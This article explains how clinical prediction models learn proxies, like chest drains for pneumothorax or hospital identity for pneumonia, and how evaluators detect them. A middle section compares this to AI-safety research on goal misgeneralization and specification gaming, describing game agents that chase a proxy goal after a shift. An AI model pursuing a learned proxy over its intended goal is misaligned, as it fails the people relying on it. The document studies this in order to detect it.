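# Detecting when clinical AI has learned a proxy for its intended target

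## What does it mean for a clinical model to learn a proxy, and why does a shift expose it?

A clinical prediction model uses patient data, such as an X-ray or a hospital record, to detect a disease or estimate a risk. Training adjusts the model until its outputs closely match the recorded answers for past cases. Any pattern that predicts the recorded answer improves the match, including patterns that no doctor would accept as a sign of the disease. A learned proxy is one of these patterns, a feature of the input that accompanied the disease in the training cases and that the model relies on instead of, or alongside, signs of the disease itself. The error stays hidden while the feature and the disease occur together, and appears when a change in patients, equipment or medical practice breaks that association.

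A much-studied example is pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. Doctors commonly treat it with a chest drain, a tube through the chest wall that lets the trapped air out and is easy to see on an X-ray. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, reviewed the errors of a classifier for CXR14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. A radiologist noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it missed had no drain. Four in five of the pneumothoraces in the test set had one, and the classifier performed much better on those. A classifier that relies on the drain works best on patients who have already been diagnosed and less well on untreated patients, who are in more danger because an untreated pneumothorax can kill, while a treated one is usually benign.

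"Shortcut" is the most common of several names for this problem. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) lists "artifacts", "bias" and "hidden stratification" as near-synonyms that make related research hard to find. In *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models*, Pathak, Gupta and Jain (2026) prefer "Clever Hans effect", after a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its handler's posture and expression.

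### The two gaps

A clinical model's target, label and learned rule can differ. The target is the clinical fact or need that the model is meant to estimate. The label is the recorded value that developers train it to predict. The learned rule is how the trained model actually gets from its inputs to its output.

The gap between target and label arises before training. Developers often create it by choosing a substitute label because it is easy to record, such as the cost of a patient's care in place of the patient's need for care. Ordinary record-keeping can also create it. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined MURA, a collection of limb X-rays labelled "normal" or "abnormal". The "abnormal" label had been given to 92% of the fractures identified in a radiologist's second reading, but to only 60% of the cases of degenerative joint disease. They suspect that radiologists tend to leave unimportant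 findings out of their reports, which would make labels from clinical practice least reliable for the findings that seemed least urgent.

Even if every X-ray in a pneumothorax dataset is labelled correctly, a model trained on it can learn to detect the chest drain instead of the disease. Pathak and colleagues express the condition for this formally. Let x be the whole input, y the label, and z some part of x that does not belong to the disease. If the probability of y given z is about the same as the probability of y given x in the training data, then a model of the form f(x) = g(z), which ignores the rest of the image, achieves nearly the lowest possible training error. In practice the reliance is usually partial, and both the drain and the appearance of the lung contribute to the score.

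Comparing a model's predictions with test labels cannot reveal a gap between target and label, however large the test set, because the test labels have the same fault as the training labels. Finding that gap requires some other measurement of the target. The comparison can reveal a gap between label and learned rule if the test set has enough disagreement cases, meaning patients for whom the proxy and the target give different answers. For the drain, these are patients with a pneumothorax and no drain, and patients who have a drain for some other reason. Evaluators usually test on a random part of the original dataset, where these cases are no more common than in the training data. Pathak and colleagues observe that a random split carries the same biases into both parts and so masks the model's reliance on the proxy.

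### Three measures of performance

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the model flags. The model flags patients who score above a threshold, so a lower threshold finds more patients with the condition but also causes more false alarms among those without it.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that the model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A high AUROC does not show which features the model used to rank patients. If 80% of pneumothorax patients and 5% of other patients had chest drains, a program that detected only drains, and did so perfectly, would have an AUROC of 0.875 for pneumothorax, which would look respectable for a diagnostic tool. If only 10% of pneumothorax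 patients had drains and the rate in other patients stayed at 5%, its AUROC would be 0.525.

Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. Among patients to whom a well-calibrated model assigns a 30% risk, about 30 in 100 have the condition. Researchers usually draw calibration as a curve. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026), a study of a model that links medical images with text, groups predictions into bins and plots each bin's mean predicted probability against the fraction of its cases that are positive. Points on the diagonal indicate perfect calibration, and points above it indicate that the predicted risks were too low. Halving every risk predicted by a well-calibrated model would ruin its calibration but leave its AUROC unchanged, because AUROC depends only on how the model ranks patients. A model that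 has learned a proxy may also look well calibrated overall because its errors can cancel, for example when it overestimates risk for patients with drains and underestimates it for patients without them.

### What changes when the data shift

A distribution shift is any difference between a model's training data and the data it is used on. Four kinds are common in clinical work.

The patient mix may change. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) found that the frequency of chest drains differs between men and women in two large chest X-ray collections, CXR14 and CheXpert. On CheXpert, a pneumothorax classifier performed significantly differently for the two sexes (p < 0.001). When the researchers balanced the data so that drains were equally common in both sexes, the difference was no longer significant (p > 0.1), and they attribute a large part of the gap to the drains. This result does not prove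 that the gap closed completely, but it suggests that if a hospital began to admit more women, the classifier's accuracy could change for a reason that has little to do with sex.

Prevalence, the share of patients who have the condition, may change while the condition looks the same. If developers calibrate a pneumothorax model in a chest unit where one X-ray in five shows the condition, and a general ward then adopts it where one in fifty does, the predicted risks will be too high. The AUROC will stay the same, because it measures how well the model ranks sick patients above well ones, regardless of how many there are of each. By Bayes' rule, an X-ray whose correct risk was 50% in the chest unit has a correct risk of about 7.5% on the ward. This miscalibration is just as large in a model that has learned no proxy.

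Equipment may change. When an eye clinic replaces its retinal camera, for example, the new images differ in colour and sharpness even though the patients' retinas have not changed. Equipment can also be the proxy. If the hospital with the sickest patients owns a particular make of scanner, traces of that scanner in the image predict disease. Pathak and colleagues list scanner type and hospital identifiers among the factors that medical imaging models have relied on.

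Finally, the relation between inputs and outcome may change, so that the same entry in a record means something different. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes an example from predicting acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. Doctors diagnose it from creatinine, a substance in the blood. Staff measured most hospital patients' creatinine in the morning, as part of a routine panel of tests, and took extra samples at other hours from patients who needed closer watching. A late-evening test was therefore a sign that a doctor was worried, whatever the result. If the hospital started testing everyone in the evening, the time of the test would no longer indicate that concern.

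Real shifts mix these kinds, and the same shift can be of different kinds for different diagnostic rules. Suppose drains become rarer among pneumothorax patients because the model is now used somewhere patients arrive untreated. For a radiologist who examines the lung, only the patient mix has changed, since a collapsed lung looks the same. For a rule that depends on the drain, the relation between input and outcome has changed, because the absence of a drain is no longer much evidence against the disease. A shift exposes a proxy to the extent that it changes how often the proxy and the target occur together. Shifts that don't change this association may cause other problems, but they don't expose the proxy.

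### Equal scores, different rules

D'Amour and colleagues showed in 2020 that the same dataset and training method can produce models that follow different rules, so testing one model is not enough to establish what the others have learned. They call a training pipeline underspecified when it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the same source. Incidental choices, not the data, determine which of these predictors it returns. One such choice is the random seed, the number that sets the model's starting values.

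Their simplest example is an epidemic. In a standard model of infection, the number of cases initially grows at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the rate of transmission and D is the average length of an infection. Early data determine this difference but not the separate values of β and D. A fast-spreading short infection and a slower-spreading long one can fit the first weeks identically, yet their forecasts of the peak can differ by orders of magnitude. In image models, the features take the place of β and D. If the drain and the collapsed lung nearly always appear together, the training data do little to determine how the model divides the weight between them.

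D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from what they call structural failure, in which a model needs the proxy to get the best possible score on the training data. In their example, doctors draw in ink on the skin around lesions they believe to be cancerous, and they may base that belief on information that the photograph does not contain. A model that uses the ink will then beat any model that does not, as long as the test photographs also have ink. Developers who remove such a proxy must accept a lower test score. In the underspecified case, another rule would have scored equally well on the test, but the pipeline had no way to prefer it.

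The team tested the idea on medical systems designed for actual use. They trained ten versions of a model for diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina, that differed only in their random starting values at the last stage of training. They then tested all ten on images from a type of camera not used in training. The AUROC varied more between versions on these images than on the standard test set (one-sided p = 0.007), although there were only 287 of them, compared with 3,712 in the standard set. Two versions with nearly identical calibration curves on each of the four familiar camera types had visibly different curves on the new one. A parallel experiment with skin photographs gave weaker evidence. Accuracy varied between versions somewhat more than chance would explain for one skin type (p = 0.03), but the variation for another was consistent with chance. The team calls these results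 exploratory.

The kidney model is the closest example to a learned proxy. The team used data from 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs to train fifteen versions of the model, using three network designs with five random seeds each. All fifteen scored similarly on the main performance measure, which combines precision and recall (34.6 to 36.6). The team then altered the test records by moving each patient's entries to a different time of day and deleting blood tests outside a basic panel. Performance fell, and the versions' scores spread apart. Two versions that differed only in their seed reversed their decisions to different degrees, and mostly for different patients at different points in their stays. As the researchers acknowledge, some of the fall is legitimate, because kidney function varies over the day and the deleted tests held real physiological information.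 But this does not explain why versions that differed only in their seed disagreed. In a preliminary further test, a version without access to the time stamp did just as well on ordinary test data, so relying on timing had not improved accuracy there.

In the same study, the team built 1,000 genetic risk scores for eye pressure from interchangeable sets of genetic markers. All performed similarly on British participants in the UK Biobank, a large health database, but their ranking there barely predicted their ranking among non-British participants (a rank correlation of 0.135). Choosing the score that performed best on British participants was therefore close to choosing at random for non-British participants.

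These systems are now old, and later models are larger and trained on far more data, but the logical point does not depend on size. Drains still affect MedCLIP, a later model: *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* reports that among CXR14 images without pneumothorax, its confidence in pneumothorax was higher when a drain was present. The experiments with seeds also imply that reliance on a proxy is a property of one particular trained model. A manufacturer that retrains on the same data with the same code may gain or lose a proxy without noticing, so finding no proxy in last year's version is weak evidence that this year's has none.

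### The same problem in AI safety

Researchers on the safety of advanced AI study a closely related failure called goal misgeneralization. Most of their examples come from reinforcement learning, in which a program (the "agent") learns to act by receiving rewards. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) describes agents trained on a video game in which they were rewarded for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so going right was a perfect proxy for getting the coin. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agents still dodged the obstacles skilfully, but they usually ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end.

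Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, distinguish this from specification gaming, where the designers' stated objective is itself flawed. In terms of the two gaps, a flawed objective is a gap between target and label, while learning something else from a correct objective is a gap between label and learned rule. Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, classifies the medical examples the same way, listing the algorithm that predicted cost in place of need under specification gaming and a study of shortcuts in detecting COVID-19 from chest X-rays under goal misgeneralization.

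The comparison is limited because an agent in a game has skills, such as jumping over obstacles, that visibly survive when its goal goes wrong, whereas a classifier only classifies. Hadshar describes a system that learned to call a skin tumour malignant when a ruler lay beside it, and notes that on more varied photographs such a system just looks incompetent. Langosco and colleagues likewise say that failures of goal and failures of capability are hard to disentangle outside reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues offer a criterion that could apply to a classifier, which is that a model counts as capable of the intended task if a little further training would make it good at that task. By that standard, a drain-dependent classifier has misgeneralized only if brief retraining would let it find pneumothoraces in patients without drains, and otherwise it never learned to detect them.

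*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) gives a precise account, useful for the clinical case, of the shift that exposes a proxy. It considers a true goal, a proxy goal and a large set of situations. A situation is non-distinguishing if every policy (way of acting) that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal. It is distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy falls short of the best possible true return by more than a fixed amount C. In a proxy-distinguishing distribution shift, distinguishing situations make up a share α of the training distribution and a larger share β of the deployment distribution. The shift is worrying when α is near zero and β is near one.

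The theorem concerns training that maximises expected return, the average over the training distribution, and stops when it comes within a tolerance ε of the best achievable value. Returns run from 0 to 1. If α ≤ ε, such training could accept a policy that is exactly optimal for the proxy in deployment but falls short of the best true return there by more than βC.

The proof uses a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere, at the expense of the true goal wherever the two conflict. In training, this policy loses nothing on the non-distinguishing situations, by definition. The distinguishing situations have share α, and it loses at most 1 on each, so its total loss is at most α, which is within the tolerance. In deployment, it loses more than C on a share β of the situations, so its total loss is more than βC.

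The theorem establishes that training may accept the proxy, but not how likely this is, which depends on which rules are easiest for the training method to learn. Experiments give some evidence, but no single percentage of distinguishing examples is safe across tasks. In two of three small maze-like games, Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that standard training kept producing the proxy until levels that distinguish it from the target made up about 10% of the training set. In the third, about 1% was enough to prevent it. In the coin game of Langosco and colleagues, placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

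These results were proved and tested for reinforcement learning, and applying them to diagnosis is an analogy. Patients correspond to situations, disagreement cases to distinguishing situations, and the share of correct answers to the return. The analogy is fair because the proof relies on little more than an average score and a rare kind of case. It also shows how small α can be. Suppose 5% of the X-rays in a training set show a pneumothorax and a fifth of those patients have no drain. X-rays of undrained pneumothorax then make up 1% of the set, so a model could miss all of them and lose only one percentage point of accuracy.

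The fit is imperfect in other respects. Developers of classifiers seldom minimise the plain error rate. The usual training loss penalises confident mistakes more heavily, which gives rare cases more influence than their number suggests. A share above the tolerance does not guarantee safety either, because the theorem describes when the proxy is possible and does not show that it is impossible otherwise. In the drain experiments in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026), 75% of the pneumothorax cases in the training data contain a drain, which is far from a perfect association. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also assume that the reward is reliable in the distinguishing situations. In medicine, this would mean that the disagreement cases are labelled correctly, but radiologists overlook some pneumothoraces. In *Pneumothorax and chest tube classification on chest x-rays*, Graf, Sitek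 and colleagues (2020) used a classifier to find missed cases in a large set of X-ray studies.

### A worked example

Suppose a hypothetical classifier has a sensitivity of 95% for pneumothorax patients who have a drain and 55% for those who do not. If a share d of the pneumothorax patients have drains, overall sensitivity is 0.95d + 0.55(1 − d), or 0.55 + 0.40d, so it falls when a shift reduces that share.

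In the hospital that supplied the training data, 80% of pneumothorax patients have a drain when the X-ray is taken, the same share as in the CXR14 test set. The model's overall sensitivity at that hospital is 87%. In an emergency department, most patients arrive untreated. If 10% of those with pneumothorax have a drain, overall sensitivity falls to 59%.

| Setting | Patients with a drain, per 1,000 with pneumothorax | Missed, with a drain | Missed, without a drain | Overall sensitivity |
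|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training hospital | 800 | 40 | 90 | 87% |
| Emergency department | 100 | 5 | 405 | 59% |
| New hospital, same treatment habits | 800 | 40 | 90 | 87% |

The model and its sensitivity for each type of patient are the same across the rows. Only the proportions of those types change, with the theorem's disagreement cases rising from 20% to 90% of pneumothorax patients.

The arithmetic alone does not show why the classifier does worse without a drain. Doctors often leave a small pneumothorax to heal by itself, so undrained cases may be harder to see, in which case even a model that ignored drains would do somewhat worse on them. Graf and colleagues report comparable performance with and without drains for a classifier that first locates the lungs and then examines small patches of them, suggesting that a large difference is avoidable.

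The last row of the table shows the converse case. A developer tests the classifier at a hospital that contributed no training data, but where doctors insert drains as early and as often as they do where the classifier was trained. Sensitivity is again 87%. The developer can truthfully report that performance held up at an independent site, even though the classifier still misses 45% of the patients without drains. Even a moderate difference in how often doctors insert drains may not reveal the proxy. Where 70% of pneumothorax patients have drains, overall sensitivity is 83%, and in a sample of 100 such patients, a difference of four percentage points could easily be due to chance. To expose the proxy, the evaluator needs a test site where many patients are X-rayed before treatment, or must measure sensitivity separately in patients without drains.

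## What do external hospitals and chosen subgroups reveal?

An evaluator who suspects a proxy can test the same trained model on different cases. External validation tests the model on data from hospitals that supplied no training data. A subgroup test measures performance separately for patients with and without the suspected proxy. A matched test set contains cases chosen so that the proxy is equally common in patients with and without the disease. Researchers also use negative controls, in which they train the same kind of model to predict something the images should contain no information about, and check whether it does better than chance.

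### Pneumonia at three hospitals

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks on chest X-rays from two American hospitals, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center and Mount Sinai. They kept X-rays from a hospital network in Indiana for external validation. A model trained on images from both hospitals had an AUROC of 0.931 on new images from those hospitals and 0.815 on the Indiana images.

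Much of the difference comes from prevalence. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the images had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% at NIH. A program that ignored the image and ranked every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH X-ray would have had an AUROC of 0.861 on the combined test set. As with the chest drain, a yes-or-no feature used alone has an AUROC of ½ + (a − b)/2, where a is the share of patients with the disease who have the feature and b is the share of other patients who have it. Here the feature is the hospital. Roughly 92% of the pneumonia images in the combined test set came from Mount Sinai, compared with 20% of the rest, so the AUROC is about 0.86. In a matched test set, a equals b, so the feature alone has an AUROC of 0.5.

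A network can use this proxy only if it can recognise the hospital from the image. Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to do that, and it correctly identified 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. The metal tokens that technicians use to mark the patient's left or right side made the task easier, but cropping them out would not have removed the proxy. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of about 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

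The combined network's scores within each hospital were much lower, at 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for NIH. Networks trained on one hospital alone did about as well there (0.802 and 0.750). Within a hospital, every image has the same origin, so recognising the hospital cannot help with the ranking. Although the combined network's score fell in Indiana, it ranked patients there at least as well as within either of its own hospitals. The combined test had overstated its ability because telling the hospitals apart raised the score, which is of no use to a doctor whose patients are all in one hospital.

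To confirm the explanation, the researchers assembled five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Pneumonia prevalence was 5% in every set, and only the split of cases between the hospitals varied.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUROC on new images from both hospitals | AUROC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
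| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted disease in the training data, the better the network did internally, but it scored lower in Indiana after training on any of the four unequal sets than after training on the balanced one. The Indiana scores are imprecise because only 39 images there showed pneumonia; the 95% confidence interval for 0.641 is 0.552 to 0.730. Even so, this is stronger evidence of a proxy than an ordinary external test can give, because the researchers controlled the association between hospital and disease.

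Without that control, a lower score at a new hospital has many possible causes. The network trained only on NIH images scored 0.750 on NIH images and 0.695 on Mount Sinai images, but the two hospitals differed in patients and labelling as well as equipment. Most of the Mount Sinai images showed inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. Mount Sinai's labelling software also counted a case as positive when the radiologist had mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility. Either difference could lower a model's score even if it had learned no proxy. Zech and colleagues point out that scores can also rise, since a model trained and tested on noisy labels may do better on an external set of clear cases that a doctor has selected.

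Training and testing at a single hospital does not avoid the problem. A network could tell whether a portable X-ray at Mount Sinai came from the wards or the emergency department, with no errors in 6,254 test images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency images with black and white reversed, which the researchers noticed only when they inspected the images by hand.

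### COVID-19 images from separate sources

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many research groups took X-rays of infected patients from one collection and X-rays of uninfected patients from another. In such a training set, any consistent difference between the collections is a perfect proxy for infection. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) reproduced this design in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, combining 408 positive images from scientific publications and websites with negative images from CXR14, which comes from a single American hospital. They report that the resulting models lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from Spain.

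The researchers expected fewer problems when they trained on the Spanish images, because the positives and negatives came from the same region. But these models also did well on internal tests and poorly on the other dataset. The Spanish negatives came from one hospital and the positives from several, and the two groups covered different periods.

DeGrave and colleagues then tested other explanations for the fall. The external task might have been harder, because images chosen for publication probably show clear signs of disease, whereas the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, and an infected patient can have a normal X-ray. To check this, the researchers relabelled the Spanish images, counting a case as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, but the gap remained. They also tried simpler networks, which might have been less prone to learning proxies, but these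 generalised no better.

Comparing only internal scores can lead a buyer to choose the model that performs worse on external data. In *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, a later study, Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023) trained one model on COVIDx, a flawed public dataset, and another on a more careful collection of X-rays from Henry Ford Health, an American hospital group. The infected and uninfected Henry Ford patients came from the same hospitals over the same months. The COVIDx model had an internal AUROC of 1.00, but between 0.57 and 0.61 on three external datasets. The Henry Ford model scored 0.78 internally and between 0.75 and 0.79 on the same three.

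A steady external score like the Henry Ford model's is good evidence against proxies peculiar to one hospital, but not against those that many hospitals share, such as the drain. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could identify a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray beam passed from front to back or back to front, at new hospitals as well as the original ones, so either could be a shared proxy for infection. Zech and colleagues give a similar example for pneumonia. Doctors order portable X-rays for patients too ill to move, so a model that uses signs of a portable machine to predict pneumonia might generalise well while giving doctors little information they did not have when they ordered the X-ray.

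DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of their models' performance came from genuine signs of COVID-19. This is a judgement because they discount both the half that disappeared in external validation and an unmeasured part of what remained.

### Patients with and without a drain

A subgroup test can reveal a proxy that hospitals share if the evaluator knows which patients have it. When Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tested the pneumothorax classifier in 2019, its AUROC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for pneumothoraces with a chest drain and 0.77 for those without. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* repeated the test in 2022 with newly trained classifiers and again found better performance with drains, but a smaller gap. One classifier scored 0.81 overall, 0.85 with drains and 0.77 without.

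A gap of this kind could also arise if the undrained pneumothoraces are smaller and so harder to see. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues report that a hip fracture model found 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of the subtle ones. Difficulty is enough to explain that difference, even if the model didn't rely on a device or marker.

Comparing the sizes of pneumothoraces can show whether size explains why a classifier performs better in patients with chest tubes. Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues (2021), in *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs*, used 3,062 X-rays of patients lying on their backs, 760 of which showed a pneumothorax. For each pneumothorax, they recorded the widest gap between the lung and the chest wall and whether the patient had a chest tube. Among the 677 patients with a pneumothorax on one side only, those without tubes did not have smaller ones. The gap was under 1 cm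 in 41% of the patients without tubes and 40% of those with them, and over 2 cm in 32% and 28%. Size therefore cannot explain why one classifier, trained on public data, had an AUROC of 0.767 for patients with tubes and 0.601 for patients without.

The same project, which included staff of the equipment maker Siemens Healthineers, produced a second classifier. Its developers outlined the pneumothorax in every positive training image. The classifier scored 0.892 in patients with tubes and 0.831 in those without, and the difference was no longer significant for pneumothoraces larger than 1 cm. That comparison included only 101 patients without tubes, so it could have missed a modest effect.

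Matching on size does not remove every difference in difficulty. One pneumothorax may be easier to see than another of the same width because of its position, the image quality or other lung disease. Patients with drains may have other visible signs of treatment, such as air under the skin or further tubes, that also help a classifier. A drained pneumothorax is measured after treatment, so patients matched on size may have had very different illnesses. Label quality may also differ if radiologists look harder for remaining air when they see a drain. Evaluators can match only on recorded information, and each added criterion leaves fewer patients to compare.

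Another study suggests that pneumothorax without a drain is not inherently too hard to detect. *Deep Learning-based Diagnosis and Localization of Pneumothorax on Portable Supine Chest X-ray* excluded all images with drains and reported AUROCs above 0.94. Its patients differed from those in the other studies, so the figures are not directly comparable.

The mix of cases can also distort comparisons between groups of patients. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026), a study of models that take both images and text, sampled the same combination of findings and labels for every demographic group, so that differences in diagnoses could not be mistaken for differences in how the models treated the groups. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification*, a mammography study, found that architectural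 distortion, a disturbance in the normal pattern of breast tissue, raised the risk of a missed abnormality even after adjusting for breast density, race and age. Race and density had no significant association with missed abnormalities.

### False alarms in patients who have recovered

A classifier may miss pneumothoraces in undrained patients because those cases are harder to see or because it relies on the drain. False alarms distinguish the two explanations. A classifier that relies on the drain will flag patients whose lung has re-expanded but who still have a drain more often than other people without a pneumothorax. Difficulty alone would not cause this difference. *Slicing Through Bias* found evidence of reliance, since its classifiers predicted pneumothorax with higher confidence when a drain was present, even in images without a pneumothorax.

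Rueckel and colleagues had 2,302 control X-rays without pneumothorax, 293 of which showed a chest tube. AUROC fell as the share of controls with tubes rose. The hardest test compared patients who had a pneumothorax and no tube with patients who had a tube and no pneumothorax. In some of these comparisons, classifiers trained on public data without outlines of the disease could no longer tell the two groups apart.

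The problem persists in recent models. In *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model*, Zhao, Cornejo Merodio and colleagues (2026) had an AI coding agent build a pneumothorax classifier, and 40% of its false alarms were on images with drains. The expected share was 16% if drains played no role. Assuming 16% of the images without a pneumothorax showed drains, the classifier raised false alarms about 3.5 times as often when a drain was present. After a clinician asked the agent to reduce the classifier's reliance on drains, the share fell to 19%, a ratio of about 1.2.

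False alarms need checking before they count as evidence. A radiologist may have overlooked a little remaining air, in which case the alarm was correct and the label wrong. A second reading of the flagged images addresses this problem. Patients may also have drains because of fluid around the lung or recent surgery, and those conditions may make their X-rays look abnormal. To account for this, the evaluator needs a comparison group with similar illnesses and no drain.

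### Questions that an X-ray should not answer

As a negative control, Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024), in *The risk of shortcutting in deep learning algorithms for medical imaging research*, trained networks to predict from knee X-rays whether patients avoided beer or refried beans. The news site ZME Science reports 73% accuracy for beer and 63% for beans, on a dataset of more than 25,000 X-rays. These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how many patients avoided each item, because always guessing the more common answer might do as well, but the site adds that the results were statistically significant.

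The networks probably predicted beer drinking from other facts that a knee X-ray does reveal. According to the same report, they identified the clinic where the image was taken with 98.2% accuracy, the patient's sex with 98.7% and race with 92.1%. If people at one clinic drink less beer than people at another, recognising the clinic helps to predict beer drinking. Dartmouth Health, the researchers' hospital system, reports that attempts to remove such information were only marginally successful because the networks then learned other patterns.

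The experiment shows that a score above chance is not evidence of a medical relationship between image and label. It doesn't show whether a network trained to detect arthritis in the same images relies on identifying the clinic. The control is also imperfect because sex is visible in the anatomy of the knee and may be associated with drinking, so part of the score may come from anatomy rather than equipment. A control is more informative if only the suspected proxy could produce a high score.

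Zhang and colleagues built a control of that kind for image contrast and sharpness. They randomly split 46,894 X-rays with no abnormal findings into two halves and altered the contrast or sharpness of one half. A network trained to tell the halves apart could not have learned anything about disease. They then applied the network to collections of COVID-19 images. Its AUROC for separating infected from uninfected patients should be about 0.5 if their images do not differ in contrast or sharpness. On COVIDx it was 0.84 for sharpness and 0.81 for contrast, while on the three external datasets it ranged from 0.45 to 0.56. They treat the external datasets as free of the problem, although the confidence interval for the highest value (0.55 to 0.57) excludes 0.5.

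Disease itself might change the contrast of an X-ray, so the team first checked the networks on the Henry Ford images, where they expected no such proxy. The scores there were also near 0.5. Developers can run this control before training a diagnostic model. It tests whether the data contain a proxy, but not whether a particular model relies on it.

The contrast network also separated real X-rays almost perfectly from ones produced by RoentGen, an image generator. If developers added generated images only to the group with a rare disease, a model could learn contrast as a proxy for that disease.

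### Proxies that nobody has listed

Subgroup and matched tests require someone to suspect the proxy and record which patients have it. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) argues that dividing patients by recorded characteristics cannot find failures caused by unrecorded properties of the image. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues had raised a similar concern about subgroup lists drawn up in advance, which are limited by what their writers know and can go out of date when a new treatment changes what appears in the images.

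A radiologist found the drain problem by looking through the classifier's errors. That approach needs no list of subgroups, but the radiologist has to recognise the pattern and may overlook a rare one. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tried an automatic search. They grouped the pneumothorax images by the features the network had computed, then compared a group with many errors to a group with few. Drains appeared in 17% of the high-error group and 84% of the low-error group, so a person inspecting both groups would probably have noticed the difference. The same method failed on limb X-rays, where metal implants were almost equally common in both groups (29% and 26%).

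*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes* points out that searches of this kind can miss the property that causes the errors, because training encourages networks to discard irrelevant variation and the features may hold little trace of it. This problem is more serious for failures caused by poor image quality than for learned proxies, since a model must represent a proxy in some form to rely on it. Even then, the proxy may be too mixed with other information for simple grouping to separate.

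Labelling a suspected proxy takes further work. CXR14 has no drain labels, so the coding agent used by Zhao and colleagues trained a separate drain detector on a small public dataset. The detector found every drain in its test set and was 97.1% accurate overall. Even a low error rate matters when the proxy is rare. If 5% of images have a drain and the detector finds them all but also wrongly reports a drain in 3% of the other images, more than a third of the images it labels as having a drain don't have one. Human labels are not always better, and the 2026 study of MedCLIP had to deal with faulty drain annotations.

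Pathology has a similar need for records. Laboratories stain tissue differently and use different scanners to digitise the slides, so a slide, like an X-ray, may show which site prepared it. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* advises separate tests for relevant subsets, including different scanning equipment, which is possible only if the dataset records which slides belong to each. Holding out whole laboratories, instead of a random share of the slides, also prevents a model from scoring well by recognising a site it saw in training. An evaluator can also examine a foundation model, which is a large network trained on many slides and then adapted to particular tasks. The evaluator trains a simple classifier to identify the laboratory from the network's features, as Zech and colleagues did with hospitals and X-rays. A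 high score would show that site information is available to any diagnostic model built on those features.

Few developers appear to run such tests. Vásquez-Venegas, Wu and colleagues screened 173 papers and analysed 37 in detail for their 2024 review, *Detecting and Mitigating the Clever Hans Effect in Medical Imaging*. They conclude that most machine learning studies in medical imaging neither test for learned proxies nor report on them.

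## What do tests that alter the input or look inside the model reveal?

Comparing groups of patients always leaves some doubt about the cause of a difference, because patients with and without a drain differ in other ways too. An evaluator can reduce that doubt by changing one thing in a patient's image or record, or by examining the network's internal calculations. These tests can support three claims, from weakest to strongest: that the network holds information about the proxy, that its predictions vary with that information, and that changing the proxy alone changes the prediction. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) warn in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* that people often treat evidence for the first claim as proof that a model relies on the proxy.

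### Linear probes

A neural network processes an image in layers, each of which turns the numbers it receives into new numbers called activations. The evaluator trains a linear probe, a simple model, to predict the suspected proxy from one layer's activations. The probe computes w·a + b, where a is the list of activations. Training adjusts only the weights w and the constant b, while the network stays frozen. Because the probe is so simple, it can succeed only if the layer already holds the information in an accessible form.

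Brown and colleagues used probes to measure how much chest X-ray networks had learned about patients' ages. They had trained the networks to detect conditions such as pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) without giving them the ages. A probe on the last layer before the effusion network's output predicted age with an average error of 11.9 years, compared with 13.6 years for guessing the average age for everyone and 6.4 years for a network trained specifically to predict age. The effusion network therefore contained some information about age, though much less than the images do.

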